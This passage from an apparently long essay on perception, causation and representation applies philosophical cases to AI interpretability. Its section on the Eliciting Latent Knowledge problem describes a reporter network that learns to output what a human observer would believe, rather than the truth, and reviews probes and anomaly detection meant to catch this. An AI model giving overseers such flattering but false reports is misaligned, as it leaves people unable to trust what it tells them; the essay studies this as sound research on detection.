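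The wizard case shows that the choice of alternative scenes also matters, though Lewis didn't notice this at first. In a 1986 postscript, which Noe and Thompson reprint, he reports that Cliff Landesman had pointed out a mistake two years earlier: the wizard's victim meets Lewis's own conditions for seeing. The actual scene causes a matching experience, and so would a wide range of others, namely all the ordinary scenes without a wizard. Lewis still held that the victim doesn't see, but he now had to rely on secondary considerations: the mechanism is abnormal, the chance of a match was low, and the successful scene is isolated. He calls the last of these the Island Effect and credits the idea to John Bigelow. Tests on very different scenes therefore can't replace tests of small changes to the scene in question. The victim's experience would match every time if a tester replaced the wizard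 with beaches and street corners, but would almost certainly never match if the tester only moved the wizard's hat.

### The censor

Lewis's last case is the most difficult for his analysis. A viewer's eyes are working normally, and the scene causes a matching experience through them. But a censor is standing by who would produce the same experience by other means if the scene were any different. The censor does nothing because the actual scene already causes the experience the censor wants the viewer to have.

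Lewis argues that the viewer does not see, even though the censor stays idle. The scene causes the experience, but no change to the scene would have changed the experience, because the censor would have stepped in. The viewer therefore can't tell scenes apart by sight, and the match is a lucky accident. One might object that an idle bystander can hardly make someone blind, and that we should imagine a different scene while keeping the censor idle. Lewis answers that the censor is idle only because the scene is right, so we have no reason to hold its idleness fixed. Ordinary vision may also depend on many things not interfering, and we don't hold all of those fixed when we consider what someone would have seen.

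Two years later, the same journal published a reply, *Censored Vision* (Le Catt, 1982), which treats the censor as a clear case of seeing and reports that the great majority of those consulted agreed. Lewis wrote the reply himself under the name of his cat, Bruce Le Catt, and it appears in *Papers by David Lewis*, a list of his publications. In the 1986 postscript, he agreed with the reply about why people are inclined to say that the censored viewer sees, but he still thought they were wrong.

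### Changing the middle of the chain

Le Catt's correction uses the stages between the scene and the experience. Suppose the viewer is looking at a red door, and the censor wants the experience to be of a red door. The censor checks the eye's signal near the eye and, if necessary, cuts it off near the brain and substitutes another. An experimenter can change either the door or the signal after it has been checked but before it reaches the point where the censor can replace it.

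| What the experimenter does | Signal where the censor checks | Signal further along | Censor | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Red | Red | Idle | Red door |
| Paints the door blue | Blue | Blue | Steps in | Red door |
| Leaves the door red and changes only the later signal | Red | Blue | Idle | Blue door |

Painting the door alerts the censor, so the result comes from the censor rather than the eye. To find out what the normal mechanism does with a "blue" signal, the experimenter has to leave the door red and introduce the signal after the censor's check. A "blue" signal at that point doesn't imply that the door was blue, because the experimenter set the signal directly and left everything before it unchanged.

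In the resulting pattern, which Le Catt calls *stepwise dependence*, the signal depends on the door and the experience depends on the signal, but the experience doesn't depend on the door. These links don't combine as we would usually expect, because they concern different situations. If the door were blue, the signal would be blue and the censor would be active, but if only the later signal were blue, the censor would be idle. Le Catt therefore proposes that a viewer sees if the scene causes a matching experience as part of a suitable pattern of direct or stepwise dependence.

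An experimenter needs evidence that the door affects the signal and that the signal affects the experience. Without the second, the signal might follow the door but have no effect on the experience, as in the decoy device. A signal unrelated to the door could also affect the experience, so the experimenter should introduce the same signal that a blue door would have produced. Activation patching does the equivalent in a neural network.

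The experimenter also has to change the signal between the censor's check and its interference. An earlier change would alert the censor, and after the interference the signal would no longer vary with the door. If there are two censors in sequence, the experimenter may have to divide the chain into three steps, and more censors may require more steps. Le Catt admits that the method gives no clear result when the censor is part of the visual mechanism itself, because there may then be no part of the chain between the check and the interference.

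### Making a difference and producing

Part of the disagreement about the censor may come from the word "cause". *Two Concepts of Causation* (Ned Hall, 2004) argues that the word covers two relations. One is *dependence*, which means the effect would not have happened without the cause, and the other is *production*, which means the cause brings the effect about. The two usually occur together, but each can occur without the other.

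In Hall's example of production without dependence, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have broken anyway, but plainly Suzy's rock broke it. In a variation Hall owes to Steve Yablo, Suzy's throw doesn't even affect when or how the bottle breaks. Billy throws a "Smart Rock" with a computer and engine on board, which would have intervened at the slightest deviation to make the bottle break in exactly the same way and at the same moment. Like the censor, the Smart Rock never has to act, and few people would deny that Suzy's throw caused the break.

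Hall illustrates dependence without production with a bombing mission. Suzy flies the bomber, and hundreds of miles away Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have shot her down. The bombing would not have happened without Billy, but nothing passes from his plane to hers, and she never learns of the fight.

Hall holds that production and dependence are both real relations, governed by different principles. When one event produces another, a continuous chain of events connects them, and whether that chain is causal depends on the chain itself and the laws of nature, not on what else is nearby. Neither principle holds for dependence. On this account, the red door produces the censored viewer's experience even though the experience doesn't depend on the door. Lewis and his critics could both have been right about the facts and disagreed about which relation seeing requires.

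Justin Tiehen argues in *Perception as Controlled Hallucination* that seeing an object requires production, which he understands as a physical process that carries something like energy from the object to the viewer. He separates production from counterfactual dependence by adding a censor to Grice's clock example. An apparatus is ready to give the viewer the impression of a clock, but a detector in the shelf delays it whenever a clock is there, so light from the real clock produces the impression first. The viewer would have had the same impression without the clock, but Tiehen thinks it obvious that the viewer sees the clock.

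He then reverses the arrangement. The detector now switches the apparatus off if the clock is missing and does nothing if the clock is there. Since the clock is there, the detector does nothing and the apparatus produces the impression. The impression depends on the clock, but no light or energy from the clock helps to produce it. Tiehen says the viewer plainly doesn't see the clock, since the only addition to Grice's original case is a detector that sends no signal.

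I think this second case supports production less strongly than Tiehen suggests. His detector distinguishes only two situations, clock and no clock. If someone painted the clock green or moved its hands, the viewer's impression would stay the same. The case therefore resembles the light meter, and Lewis could argue, without mentioning energy, that the viewer doesn't see because the detector makes too few distinctions. A fairer comparison would need thousands of detectors, each holding back a signal when some detail of the scene was present, so that the impression matched the clock in every respect and changed whenever it did. Such a device would be much like a prosthetic eye, and its wearer would not obviously be blind.

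Real processes also often work by preventing something. Tiehen discusses the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer's argument that shooting someone in the heart kills by preventing oxygenated blood from reaching the brain. If only production counted, the shot would not cause the death. Tiehen accepts that dependence is the right notion for deaths but thinks perception needs a more physical connection. Yet human vision seems to include a step of the same kind, because light makes the eye's receptor cells release less of their chemical messenger. Shadows, holes and perfectly black objects are also a problem for production, since they send no light to the eye. Tiehen suggests that we may see the lining of a hole rather than the hole, or that perfectly black things really are invisible.

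Absences also pose a problem for explaining perception by dependence. Jean-Paul Sartre described looking round a café for his friend Pierre and seeing that he wasn't there. Sartre's experience would have been different if Pierre had been there, but also if the Duke of Wellington had. Tiehen argues that if dependence were enough, Sartre would have seen the absence of everyone who wasn't in the café.

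Tiehen applies his view to *predictive processing*, a family of theories on which higher stages of the visual system predict the signals arriving at lower ones, and the lower stages pass up only the errors. When a prediction is right, they pass nothing up. In much the same way, a friend who has agreed to meet your plane unless you call learns from your silence that you are coming. Production then fails to connect the object to the higher stages, so Tiehen infers that, if such theories are true, much of what we call seeing is accurate hallucination. It is "controlled" because an error signal would have corrected it if it had been wrong. He suggests several ways to avoid this conclusion. One is that contact at the lowest stage might be enough, just as a baseball touches the bat even though only part of the ball does. He also concedes that one could take the conclusion as a reason to reject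 the production view, which seems to me the more natural response.

### How widely people share these judgements

These arguments rely heavily on what seems obvious. *Folk Intuitions about the Causal Theory of Perception* (Roberts, Allen and Schmidtke, 2016) tested whether people without philosophical training agree with Grice. The researchers recruited 140 people, mostly students, and analysed the answers of 68 who had no such training and had answered every comprehension question correctly. Participants read short descriptions and rated from 1 to 10 how far they agreed that they would see the object in front of them.

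Participants clearly agreed with Grice when something blocked the view. The average rating was 2.1 for a pillar behind a mirror and 2.4 for a dog in front of someone whose virtual reality headset was showing a similar dog, compared with 9.4 for an ordinary tomato. The averages were higher when a scientist was stimulating the viewer's brain to produce the impression of a clock (4.4) and for a snake in front of someone whose drug-induced hallucination happened to match it (4.7). Opinion on these two cases was sharply divided. For the snake, 22 percent of participants gave the lowest rating and 21 percent the highest.

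Roberts and colleagues conclude that most people agree that seeing an object requires a clear line of sight, but many don't accept the more general requirement of a causal link. Two of the four test cases, the dog and the clock, also stated that the viewer's experience would stay the same without the object. This statement had no significant effect on the ratings. The researchers warn that participants may have assumed the same in the other two cases, so the result doesn't show that participants think it unimportant whether the experience depends on the object.

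The sample was small, and almost half the recruits made mistakes on the comprehension questions and were excluded. The survey also didn't include a censor or Tiehen's detector, so it can't show which kind of causation people have in mind. It does weaken the claim that a causal condition is part of what everyone means by "see". An experiment can test whether the clock affected the impression even if people disagree about what "see" means.

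### When a backup hides a cause

A backup can be an ordinary object rather than a wizard or a censor. Snowdon mentions a man looking at a coin with an identical coin directly behind it. The man sees the front coin, even though removing it would leave his view unchanged. Turning the front coin over or painting it would be a better test, because either would change the view. With a complete censor, no change to the scene would affect the view.

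Suppose an engineer adds a guard circuit to the camera device. The guard monitors the signal close to the lens and forces the report to "on" whenever that signal goes dark. While the lamp is lit, the guard is idle and the camera signal produces the report. If a tester switches the lamp off, the report stays "on", so from outside the device behaves like a sign with the word "on" painted on it. The tester can correctly conclude that the report doesn't depend on the lamp, but not that the lamp played no part in producing it. To detect the lamp's role, the tester has to leave the lamp lit and force the camera wire to "off" beyond the point that the guard monitors. The report will then change, which shows that the camera signal was producing it. Since that signal also follows the lamp, the lamp was causing the report through the signal.

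Which result matters depends on what the tester wants to know. Someone deciding whether to rely on the device should side with Lewis, because a report that would have been "on" either way is no evidence about the lamp. An engineer who plans to remove the guard needs to know about the camera, because without the guard the device will start to follow the lamp again. The same problem can arise inside a neural network. Some components can take over when researchers disable others, so an unchanged output doesn't prove that the disabled part was doing nothing.

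## Could two systems be identical inside while only one tracks its surroundings?

Opening the case distinguished the timer device from the decoy, but it can't settle every question of this kind. Suppose one copy of the camera device faces the lamp, while a small screen covers the lens of a second copy and plays an old recording that happens to give it exactly the same light. All the voltages in the two devices match, and both report "on", so a technician with a complete record of both could not tell which one was facing the lamp. Forcing a wire wouldn't help either, since it would change both reports in the same way. Switching the lamp off would show that only the first device tracks it, because only that device's report would change.

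The recording has to be independent of the lamp. If the screen showed a live picture of the lamp, the second device would also track the lamp, though less directly.

Philosophers usually discuss this question using people rather than devices. French and Phillips (2023), in *Naïve Realism, the Slightest Philosophy, and the Slightest Science*, compare someone looking at an ancient oak in a park with a brain in a vat in empty space, whose visual cortex is stimulated to produce the same kind of experience. Logue and Raleigh point out in *What Can the Naïve Realist Say about Total Hallucinations?* that the two can't match completely, because the brain in the vat lacks the early activity that light sets off in the eyes. They require a match only in the last stage, which is the activity that early visual processing normally causes and that leads to judgements about what is there.

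What counts as "inside" therefore depends on where we draw the boundary. The boundary is at the lens for the two devices and some way behind the eyes for the two brains. For an AI model that reads image files, the boundary is at the file, so even a complete record of the model's activations can't show whether a camera or an image generator produced the file.

### What the two perceivers share

The obvious description, which philosophers call the common-kind view, is that the person in the park and the brain in the vat have the same kind of experience with different causes. *Disjunctivists* accept that the brain in the vat can't tell its experience from seeing an oak, but they hold that seeing and hallucinating are different kinds of mental event.

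The name "disjunctivism" comes from J. M. Hinton's 1967 proposal about sentences such as "I seem to see a flash of light". Hinton took this to be short for "Either I see a flash of light, or I have an illusion of one", which can be true of both people without reporting anything they share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Disjunctive Theory of Perception* (2009) recounts a weakness in this argument pointed out by Paul Snowdon, who later developed disjunctivism himself. "She wrote down either 2 or an odd prime number" is also an either/or sentence, but it is equivalent to "She wrote down a prime number", which names something common to both cases. The either/or form therefore doesn't settle whether the two people share anything.

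John McDowell argues that if seeing an oak gives someone no better grounds for belief than hallucinating one, it is hard to see how they could ever know by looking that an oak is there. On his view, someone who sees an oak is aware of the fact that it is there, and that fact is part of their grounds for belief. Crispin Wright objects that this doesn't help people who want to know whether they are seeing or hallucinating. The camera device has the same limitation, since nothing inside it guarantees that it is facing a lamp.

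M. G. F. Martin defends disjunctivism because he is a *naive realist*. Naive realists hold that the perceived object is literally part of the experience of seeing it. French and Phillips compare this to a car crashing into a wall, where the car and the wall are both parts of the crash and it could not have happened without them. The brain in the vat has no oak to see, so on this view its experience must be of some other kind.

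Disjunctivism isn't refuted by the fact that the two experiences seem the same, because different kinds of things can seem alike. A bar of soap can look just like a lemon, in an example French and Phillips take from J. L. Austin. Scott Sturgeon argues for the common-kind view from what people do. People duck when they seem to see a rock flying at them, whether or not the rock is real, and he argues that a shared mental state is the simplest explanation. Disjunctivists can reply that a person hallucinating ducks because they can't tell that they aren't seeing a rock.

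### The causal argument and screening off

Howard Robinson's causal argument tries to show that the two experiences must be of the same kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Perception* presents it with someone who sees a snow-covered churchyard:

1. A certain brain state immediately precedes the experience of seeing the churchyard.
2. A scientist could produce the same brain state in a laboratory, and the person would hallucinate a churchyard.
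3. The same kind of immediate cause produces the same kind of effect.
4. The two experiences are therefore of the same kind.

Naive realists reject the third step. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disjunctivism* adapts an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske, in which forgers copy the machine that prints banknotes. Their notes come from an identical press but are still counterfeit, because whether a note is genuine depends on more than the last stage of production. Martin argues similarly that the churchyard is part of the experience as well as one of its causes, so no brain state could produce that experience by itself.

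Grice's case of the stimulated brain is a problem for this reply. The person has the right brain state and a real clock is present, so if a hallucination lacked only an object, this one should count as seeing the clock. Moran, in *Naïve Realism, Hallucination, and Causation*, concludes that naive realists should also require the object to cause the experience in the standard way.

A second version of the argument starts from the hallucination in the laboratory, an experience of kind H. The brain state alone seems enough to produce H. Someone who is really looking at the churchyard has the same brain state, so their experience must also be of kind H. This doesn't contradict naive realism yet, because one experience can belong to two kinds. But H fully explains why it seems to the person in the laboratory that a churchyard is there. It should then be enough to explain why it seems that way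 to the person outdoors, so the real churchyard's role as part of the experience seems to explain nothing.

Philosophers call this the *screening-off problem*, borrowing a term from probability theory. A screens off B from C if, once we know A, learning B doesn't change the probability of C:

P(C | A, B) = P(C | A).

In the camera device, once you know the voltage on the wire, knowing the lamp's state doesn't help you predict the report.

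Martin accepts that the two experiences share a kind, but describes that kind in purely negative terms. To hallucinate a churchyard in this way is just to be in a state that one can't tell, by reflection, from seeing a churchyard. Seeing a churchyard trivially meets this description too. Martin then argues that such a property can't make seeing redundant, because it explains things only through its relation to seeing. He compares it to a bag's being unattended at an airport. Even a harmless unattended bag causes a security alert, but only because some unattended bags contain bombs, so bombs are still relevant to the explanation. Similarly, hallucinating a spider makes James shriek because he can't tell it from seeing a spider, and seeing a spider makes him shriek.

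Many philosophers doubt that this is all there is to a vivid hallucination. Susanna Siegel objects that a dog can presumably hallucinate but can't reflect on its experiences. Benj Hellie, in *The "screening-off" argument for epistemic disjunctivism*, argues that Martin hasn't excluded every positive account, because matching hallucinations might differ from one another in their basic nature. Moran avoids the negative account by denying that the brain state is enough for H. On this proposal, a hallucination must have a deviant cause and seeing a standard one, so nobody who is really seeing can have an experience of kind H. Logue and Raleigh explore the view that no hallucination can both involve no outside object and be indistinguishable from seeing. On one version, the brain in the vat perceives parts of the apparatus.

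These positions all imply the same result for any test of a device. Everyone agrees that the two brains match in the relevant stage, and that felling the oak would change only one of the experiences. But screening off matters to interpretability, because a neural network's output depends on the scene only through the network's activations. A complete account of how the activations produced an answer therefore need not mention the scene. It can explain why the model gave that answer, but it can't show whether the answer would have changed with the scene.

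### What a state is about

In the device with the covered lens, the signal still follows the recording. One could say that it represents the lamp wrongly or the recording correctly. Choosing between these descriptions requires a theory of what makes a state about one thing rather than another.

Resemblance alone doesn't determine what a picture represents. Dennis Stampe pointed out in 1977 that a photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin, Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy because she was in front of the camera. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces to this idea a family of theories on which a state is about whatever causes it in the right way. Most of the work in developing these theories is specifying what counts as the right way.

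A network might have an internal state D that becomes active when its camera sends it a picture of a diamond. Sometimes the camera is pointing at a diamond and sometimes at a photograph of one. The network is mistaken about the photographs if D means "diamond", but it is never mistaken if D means "diamond or photograph of a diamond". A causal theory needs a reason to prefer the first reading, because otherwise any error can count as a correct report of something broader. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*.

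Dretske's theory, from 1981, starts with information. A state carries the information that something is so if, given suitable background conditions, the probability of its being so is 1 when the state occurs. If 95 of every 100 activations of D come from diamonds and 5 from photographs, then

P(diamond | D) = 0.95, but P(diamond or photograph | D) = 1.

Both diamonds and photographs of diamonds activate the network's internal state D, so D carries only the information that one or the other is present. Dretske tried to explain how a state could be wrong by proposing that the learning period determines what it represents. If the network was shown only real diamonds while learning, activating D for a photograph later would count as a mistake. Fodor replied that a photograph would have activated D during the learning period too, if the network had been shown one, so D carried only the broader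 information even then.

Stampe appealed to normal conditions instead. A fox in the fog may set off someone's "dog" state, but fog isn't a normal condition for looking at animals, so the theory doesn't count the fox as what the state is about. Other unwanted causes remain. Even in perfect light, a dog affects the brain only through an image on the retina, so the theory still has to explain why the state is about the dog and not the image.

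Fodor's solution is *asymmetric dependence*. A painted mule can make someone think "zebra", but only because zebras do. If zebras couldn't produce the thought, painted mules couldn't either, but zebras could still produce it even if painted mules never fooled anyone. By this rule, D means "diamond" if photographs activate it only because diamonds do. It isn't clear that this holds for a network trained entirely on image files. A diamond may activate D in such a network only because it produces the right sort of image, which would make D a state about images.

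Ruth Millikan and others hold that a state represents whatever it has the function of responding to, and that it gets this function from natural selection or something similar. Toads have states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and these states survived because they helped toads catch flies. That history is consistent with saying either that the states represent small, dark, moving things or that they represent flies. Training a network raises the same difficulty. If people reward it for answering "diamond" whenever the camera picture shows one, and every such picture in training is of a real diamond, the training favours detecting diamonds and detecting diamond-like pictures equally.

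These theories also imply that internal duplicates can differ in what their states are about. A brain that formed by chance could match a human brain exactly, but no selection process would have given its states a function.

### Applying the theories to language models

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) takes five conditions from theories of representation and argues that language models meet each of them. The model's internal states must carry information about the world, affect its behaviour, support something like ordinary reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and come from a selection process.

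As evidence that models carry information about the world, they cite probes that recover the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of a Llama 2 model. A probe can detect a feature that the model doesn't use, so for the causal condition they cite interventions on a model's internals. In one illustration, a model reads "I ate these", and an experimenter changes its internal representation of "these" from plural to singular. If "apple" then becomes a likelier next word than "apples", the model was using that representation. As evidence of reasoning, they describe an experiment in which GPT-4 judged whether odd household objects counted as, for example, a mop. Like people, it gave more weight to an object's structure and how someone used it than to why its maker had made it.

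Some of the evidence about structure comes from GPT-3, a text-only model that could match colour names to the numbers computers use for blues after seeing examples for reds. As for selection, training keeps the settings that reduce a model's prediction errors. Unlike mutations, the changes to these settings aren't random, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this matters to the theories.

Much of this evidence comes from different models, so it doesn't show that a single state meets all five conditions. Goldstein and Levinstein present their conditions as matters of degree that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet to some extent. They conclude that language models represent the world, but leave open whether the models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

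Goldstein and Levinstein separate representing from tracking when they answer the objection that a model trained only on text has no contact with cats. They reply that cats cause text about cats, which shapes the model, and that representing something doesn't always require being caused by it. A barometer represents a coming storm because falling air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. But the barometer doesn't track the storm. If it were in a chamber with the air pumped out, its reading would indicate a storm even if none were coming. A model could likewise represent cats by Goldstein and Levinstein's standards while its answers about a particular cat came from what people usually write.

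Meeting the five conditions also would not settle what exactly in the world the models represent. D could still mean either "diamond" or "looks like a diamond to the camera", and the difference sometimes matters in practice.

### The diamond in the vault

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, built a problem around this question in its 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. One network, the predictor, predicts what the cameras will show if the machinery carries out a given plan, and the owners choose a plan whose predicted footage shows the diamond in its place. But the footage would look the same if a thief took the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the footage accurately, the predictor may have had to predict the swap too.

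The owners therefore train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's activations and answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" They train it on cases where they know the answer. Two very different reporters would do well on these cases. One, which the report calls the direct translator, answers according to what the predictor's activations imply about the diamond. The other, the human simulator, predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and outputs that as its answer.

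| What happens | Camera footage | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves a picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

The reporters disagree only in the last row, where people who rely on the footage would give the wrong answer. If such cases enter the training data with the owners' mistaken labels, training will favour the human simulator. By adding better sensors or staging thefts, the owners could eliminate a reporter that imitates a person with only the old cameras. But a reporter that imitates a person with the new sensors would still pass these checks, and would give the wrong answer when a thief fooled the new sensors too.

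The report considers many ways to favour the direct translator and looks for a plausible case in which each would fail. One is to prefer the simpler reporter, because reading off an answer may be simpler than modelling a person. But if the predictor describes the world in terms very unlike ours, translating them could be more complicated. Preferring the faster reporter has a similar problem. Another proposal is to penalise inconsistent answers, but a reporter that simulates a person can give answers that are consistent but wrong.

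In principle, an experimenter could distinguish the two by changing the part of the predictor's internal state that concerns the diamond, leaving the predicted footage alone, and seeing whether the reporter's answer changed. But the experimenter would first have to know which activations concern the diamond, and that is most of the problem the reporter was meant to solve.

The problem is easier than that of the internal duplicate in one respect, because it assumes that the predictor's activations differ between the first row and the last and so contain the information needed to tell them apart. If a thief could fake every input the predictor receives, both rows would produce the same activations and no reporter could distinguish them, so someone would have to open the vault to check.

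Later proposals mostly try to use structure that a truthful answer should have. Burns, Ye and colleagues, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), trained a probe without telling it any correct answers. For each question, the probe assigns a probability p₁ to the answer "yes" and p₂ to the answer "no", and training minimises

(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)².

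The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one, and the second penalises probabilities near one half. But a person's opinions can satisfy both requirements as well as the truth can. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues showed this in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023). When they added the opinion of a character named Alice to the text, the probe could end up tracking her opinion. This is the same mistake as the human simulator's, and it occurred in a model that anyone can experiment on.

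Supervised probes have done better in some controlled tests. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared. The best probe recovered 75 percent of the gap between the models' truthful and untruthful performance, even on questions harder than those used to train it. The researchers could score the probe because they knew the right answers to those harder questions, but the vault's owners would not have known answers to check a probe against.

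Goldstein and Levinstein describe a newer tool that closely resembles the reporter, called an *activation oracle*. It is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers ordinary questions about them. These oracles have uncovered problems that researchers introduced by further training, including in cases far from the oracles' own training data. This is evidence that a reporter can generalise usefully, though a good enough human simulator could also achieve any success that people can verify.

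In 2022 Christiano proposed a different approach, now known as *mechanistic anomaly detection*, that doesn't require translating the predictor's concepts. The owners collect cases in which they are confident that the diamond is safe, and look for an explanation of the predictor's forecast that it will appear on camera. For each new plan, they check whether the same explanation still accounts for the forecast. If the predicted footage shows a diamond for some other reason, they reject the plan, even if they can't say what the reason is. The method needs a precise definition of when one explanation covers two cases. It also has to distinguish a harmless novelty, such as a new light bulb in the vault, from a picture of the diamond placed in front of the lens.

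## What does further interaction show that a fixed set of tests does not?

In 1904 a horse in Berlin called Hans appeared to do arithmetic. His owner, a former mathematics teacher called Wilhelm von Osten, had spent about four years teaching him with wooden pins, a counting frame and carrots. Hans answered questions by tapping a forefoot, and could apparently add, handle fractions, read, work out dates and recognise musical notes. Fraud seemed unlikely, since von Osten charged no admission and Hans also answered other people when von Osten was away.

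Thousands more correct answers would not have shown how Hans produced them. The people asking the questions nearly always knew the answers, so Hans could have been working out the number or picking up cues from the questioner.

### Separating the answer from the questioner

In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes how he tested whether the horse Hans worked out answers himself or relied on people who knew them. To test reading, he showed Hans numerals on cards that nobody else could see, then repeated the test with a questioner who knew the number. To test addition, Hans's owner, von Osten, whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum.

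| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Hans also got 4 of 14 calendar questions right when the questioner didn't know the answer. But the horse's keeper was standing nearby and knew what day of the week those four dates fell on. The keeper and the horse both failed on more remote dates.

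Hans was evidently getting something from people, but it wasn't clear what. Von Osten believed that the horse could hear questions he only spoke inwardly, and his experiments seemed to support this. When he blocked the supposed sound, for example with ear-muffs, 19 of 20 answers were wrong. When he left a path for the sound, all 28 were right. Pfungst repeated the tests and got correct answers with the sound blocked, and even when he didn't think the question at all. Pfungst blamed the earlier results on von Osten's expectations. When von Osten blocked the sound, he had probably also changed his own behaviour.

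The next trials tested whether Hans needed to see the questioner. With large blinkers on, he answered correctly in 6 percent of the 35 trials in which he certainly couldn't see the questioner, and in 89 percent of the 56 in which he could. He wore the blinkers in both cases, so discomfort doesn't explain the failures. An earlier set of blinkers had been too small, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round them. He got 72 percent of those right. Anyone who counted them as trials without sight would have found him correct more than half the time, and might have concluded that he didn't need to see.

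Hans's accuracy also fell with distance from the questioner. He responded accurately up to three and a half metres away, was right only a third of the time between four and four and a half metres, and was never right beyond that.

Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten closely. Without realising it, questioners leaned forward slightly after asking a question, which started the tapping, and jerked their heads up very slightly when the count reached the right number, which stopped it. Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent until 20, Hans tapped 20. Later he took the horse's part, tapping while 25 people each thought of a number. All but two made similar movements, mostly of less than a millimetre.

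These experiments identified the cause of Hans's answers without anyone examining his brain, and they also support a conclusion about what was happening inside it. When the signal came slightly late, Hans stopped his hoof in mid-air or tapped once too often, which spectators had taken for second thoughts or miscounting. Pfungst inferred that Hans never knew in advance which tap would be the last, which means that a stored answer was not controlling the tapping.

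Pfungst's experiments left a good deal unknown. He could only suggest that a different retina, and perhaps a different brain, made horses so good at seeing small movements. He also concluded that Hans could not count, which goes slightly further than his results, since they show only that the tapping didn't depend on counting. The conclusion is still reasonable, because a horse that could count would have had every reason to do so when the cue was missing and a correct answer would earn a carrot.

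### Why it helps to choose the next test late

These tests would have been hard to write beforehand because they depended on earlier findings. There was little reason to hide the questioner until it was clear that the questioner mattered, and nobody could fake the head movement until somebody had noticed it. Von Osten, by contrast, taught lessons in a fixed order and moved on only when Hans had mastered the current one. Pfungst remarks that one question out of order, such as the logarithm of 1000, would have shown von Osten that Hans needed no time to learn new material.

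Choosing each test after seeing the earlier results also reduces the number of tests needed. Suppose a signal works up to some distance and fails beyond it, and the limit is at one of 1,000 marks. A tester who always tries the middle of the remaining range will find the limit in ten trials. A list fixed in advance needs 999, because without any one of them the tester couldn't tell which of two neighbouring marks was the limit.

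With a machine that nobody can restart or copy, choosing late can reveal something that no fixed sequence could. Suppose a device is in one of four states:

- Button A shows a red light in states 1 and 2 and a green light in states 3 and 4, and changes nothing else.
- Button B shows whether the device was in state 1 or 2. If it was in 3 or 4, B gives the same output for both and leaves the device in the same state either way.
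- Button C shows whether the device was in state 3 or 4, but erases the difference between 1 and 2.

Any fixed sequence that uses B or C must use one of them first. If B comes first, the sequence can't distinguish state 3 from state 4, and if C comes first, it can't distinguish state 1 from state 2. A tester who presses A and looks at the light can then choose the right button and identify any of the four states.

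Testing several identical copies would also solve the problem, as with Moore's machines. Researchers who can restart an AI model at will have such copies, so choosing each test after seeing earlier results mainly reduces the number of tests they need. An agent that has sent an email or spent money is harder to restart, because its surroundings have changed too.

### Learning a small machine by asking questions

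Dana Angluin's *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987) gives a procedure for choosing such tests. The learner can ask two kinds of question about an unknown finite machine. In a *membership query*, the learner asks how the machine responds to a particular sequence of inputs. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a complete machine and asks whether it always behaves like the unknown one. If it doesn't, a teacher supplies a sequence on which they differ.

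Worrell's lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages with Membership and Equivalence Queries* (2017) describe a version that works well by hand. The learner keeps a list of histories that seem to lead to different states and a list of continuations that distinguish them. Suppose the unknown device has one button and a light that is on after 2 presses, 5 presses, 8 presses and so on.

1. The learner finds that the light is off after no presses and off after one. Nothing distinguishes these histories yet, so it proposes a machine with one state, whose light is always off.
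2. The teacher answers that this is wrong, because the light is on after two presses.
3. The learner looks for the point at which its machine went wrong. The machine treated one press like none, but one further press turns the light on in the first case and not in the second. "One more press" therefore becomes a test that the learner applies to every history.

| Presses so far | Light now | Light after one more press |
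|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off | Off |
| 1 | Off | On |
| 2 | On | Off |
| 3 | Off | Off |

4. The first three rows all differ, so they need three states. The fourth matches the first, so the learner supposes that a third press returns the device to its starting state. It proposes this machine, and the teacher accepts it.

The learner needed to know what the light does after zero to four presses, and nothing else. Each counterexample adds at least one state to its list, and the list can never have more entries than the smallest machine with the right behaviour has states. For m states, k possible inputs and a longest counterexample of length n, Worrell gives a limit of m equivalence queries and

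(m + mk)m + m log n

membership queries. With a hundred states, two buttons and counterexamples of up to a hundred presses, that is fewer than 31,000. Trying every combination on the hundred-state lock described earlier could take 6 × 10²⁹ attempts.

The teacher accounts for most of the difference. When the learner proposes a lock that never opens, the teacher replies with the combination. Somebody testing an unknown device has no such teacher. Instead, they usually try many sequences and accept the proposed machine if it matches the device on all of them, but random sequences would almost never open the lock.

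The procedure also assumes that the device is deterministic, has finitely many states and can be restarted for each query, though later versions don't need restarts. A language model that picks its words partly at random and has an astronomical number of possible internal states fits these assumptions poorly. The learner's way of responding to an unexpected output still carries over. The learner finds the step at which its current account went wrong and turns that into a new test for everything else.

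### Perceiving as a skill

So far, interaction has served as evidence about a process that would be the same if nobody tested it. O'Regan and Noë (2001) give it a larger role in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*. They hold that seeing consists in exploring the world using one's grasp of *sensorimotor contingencies*, the rules by which sensory input changes as one moves.

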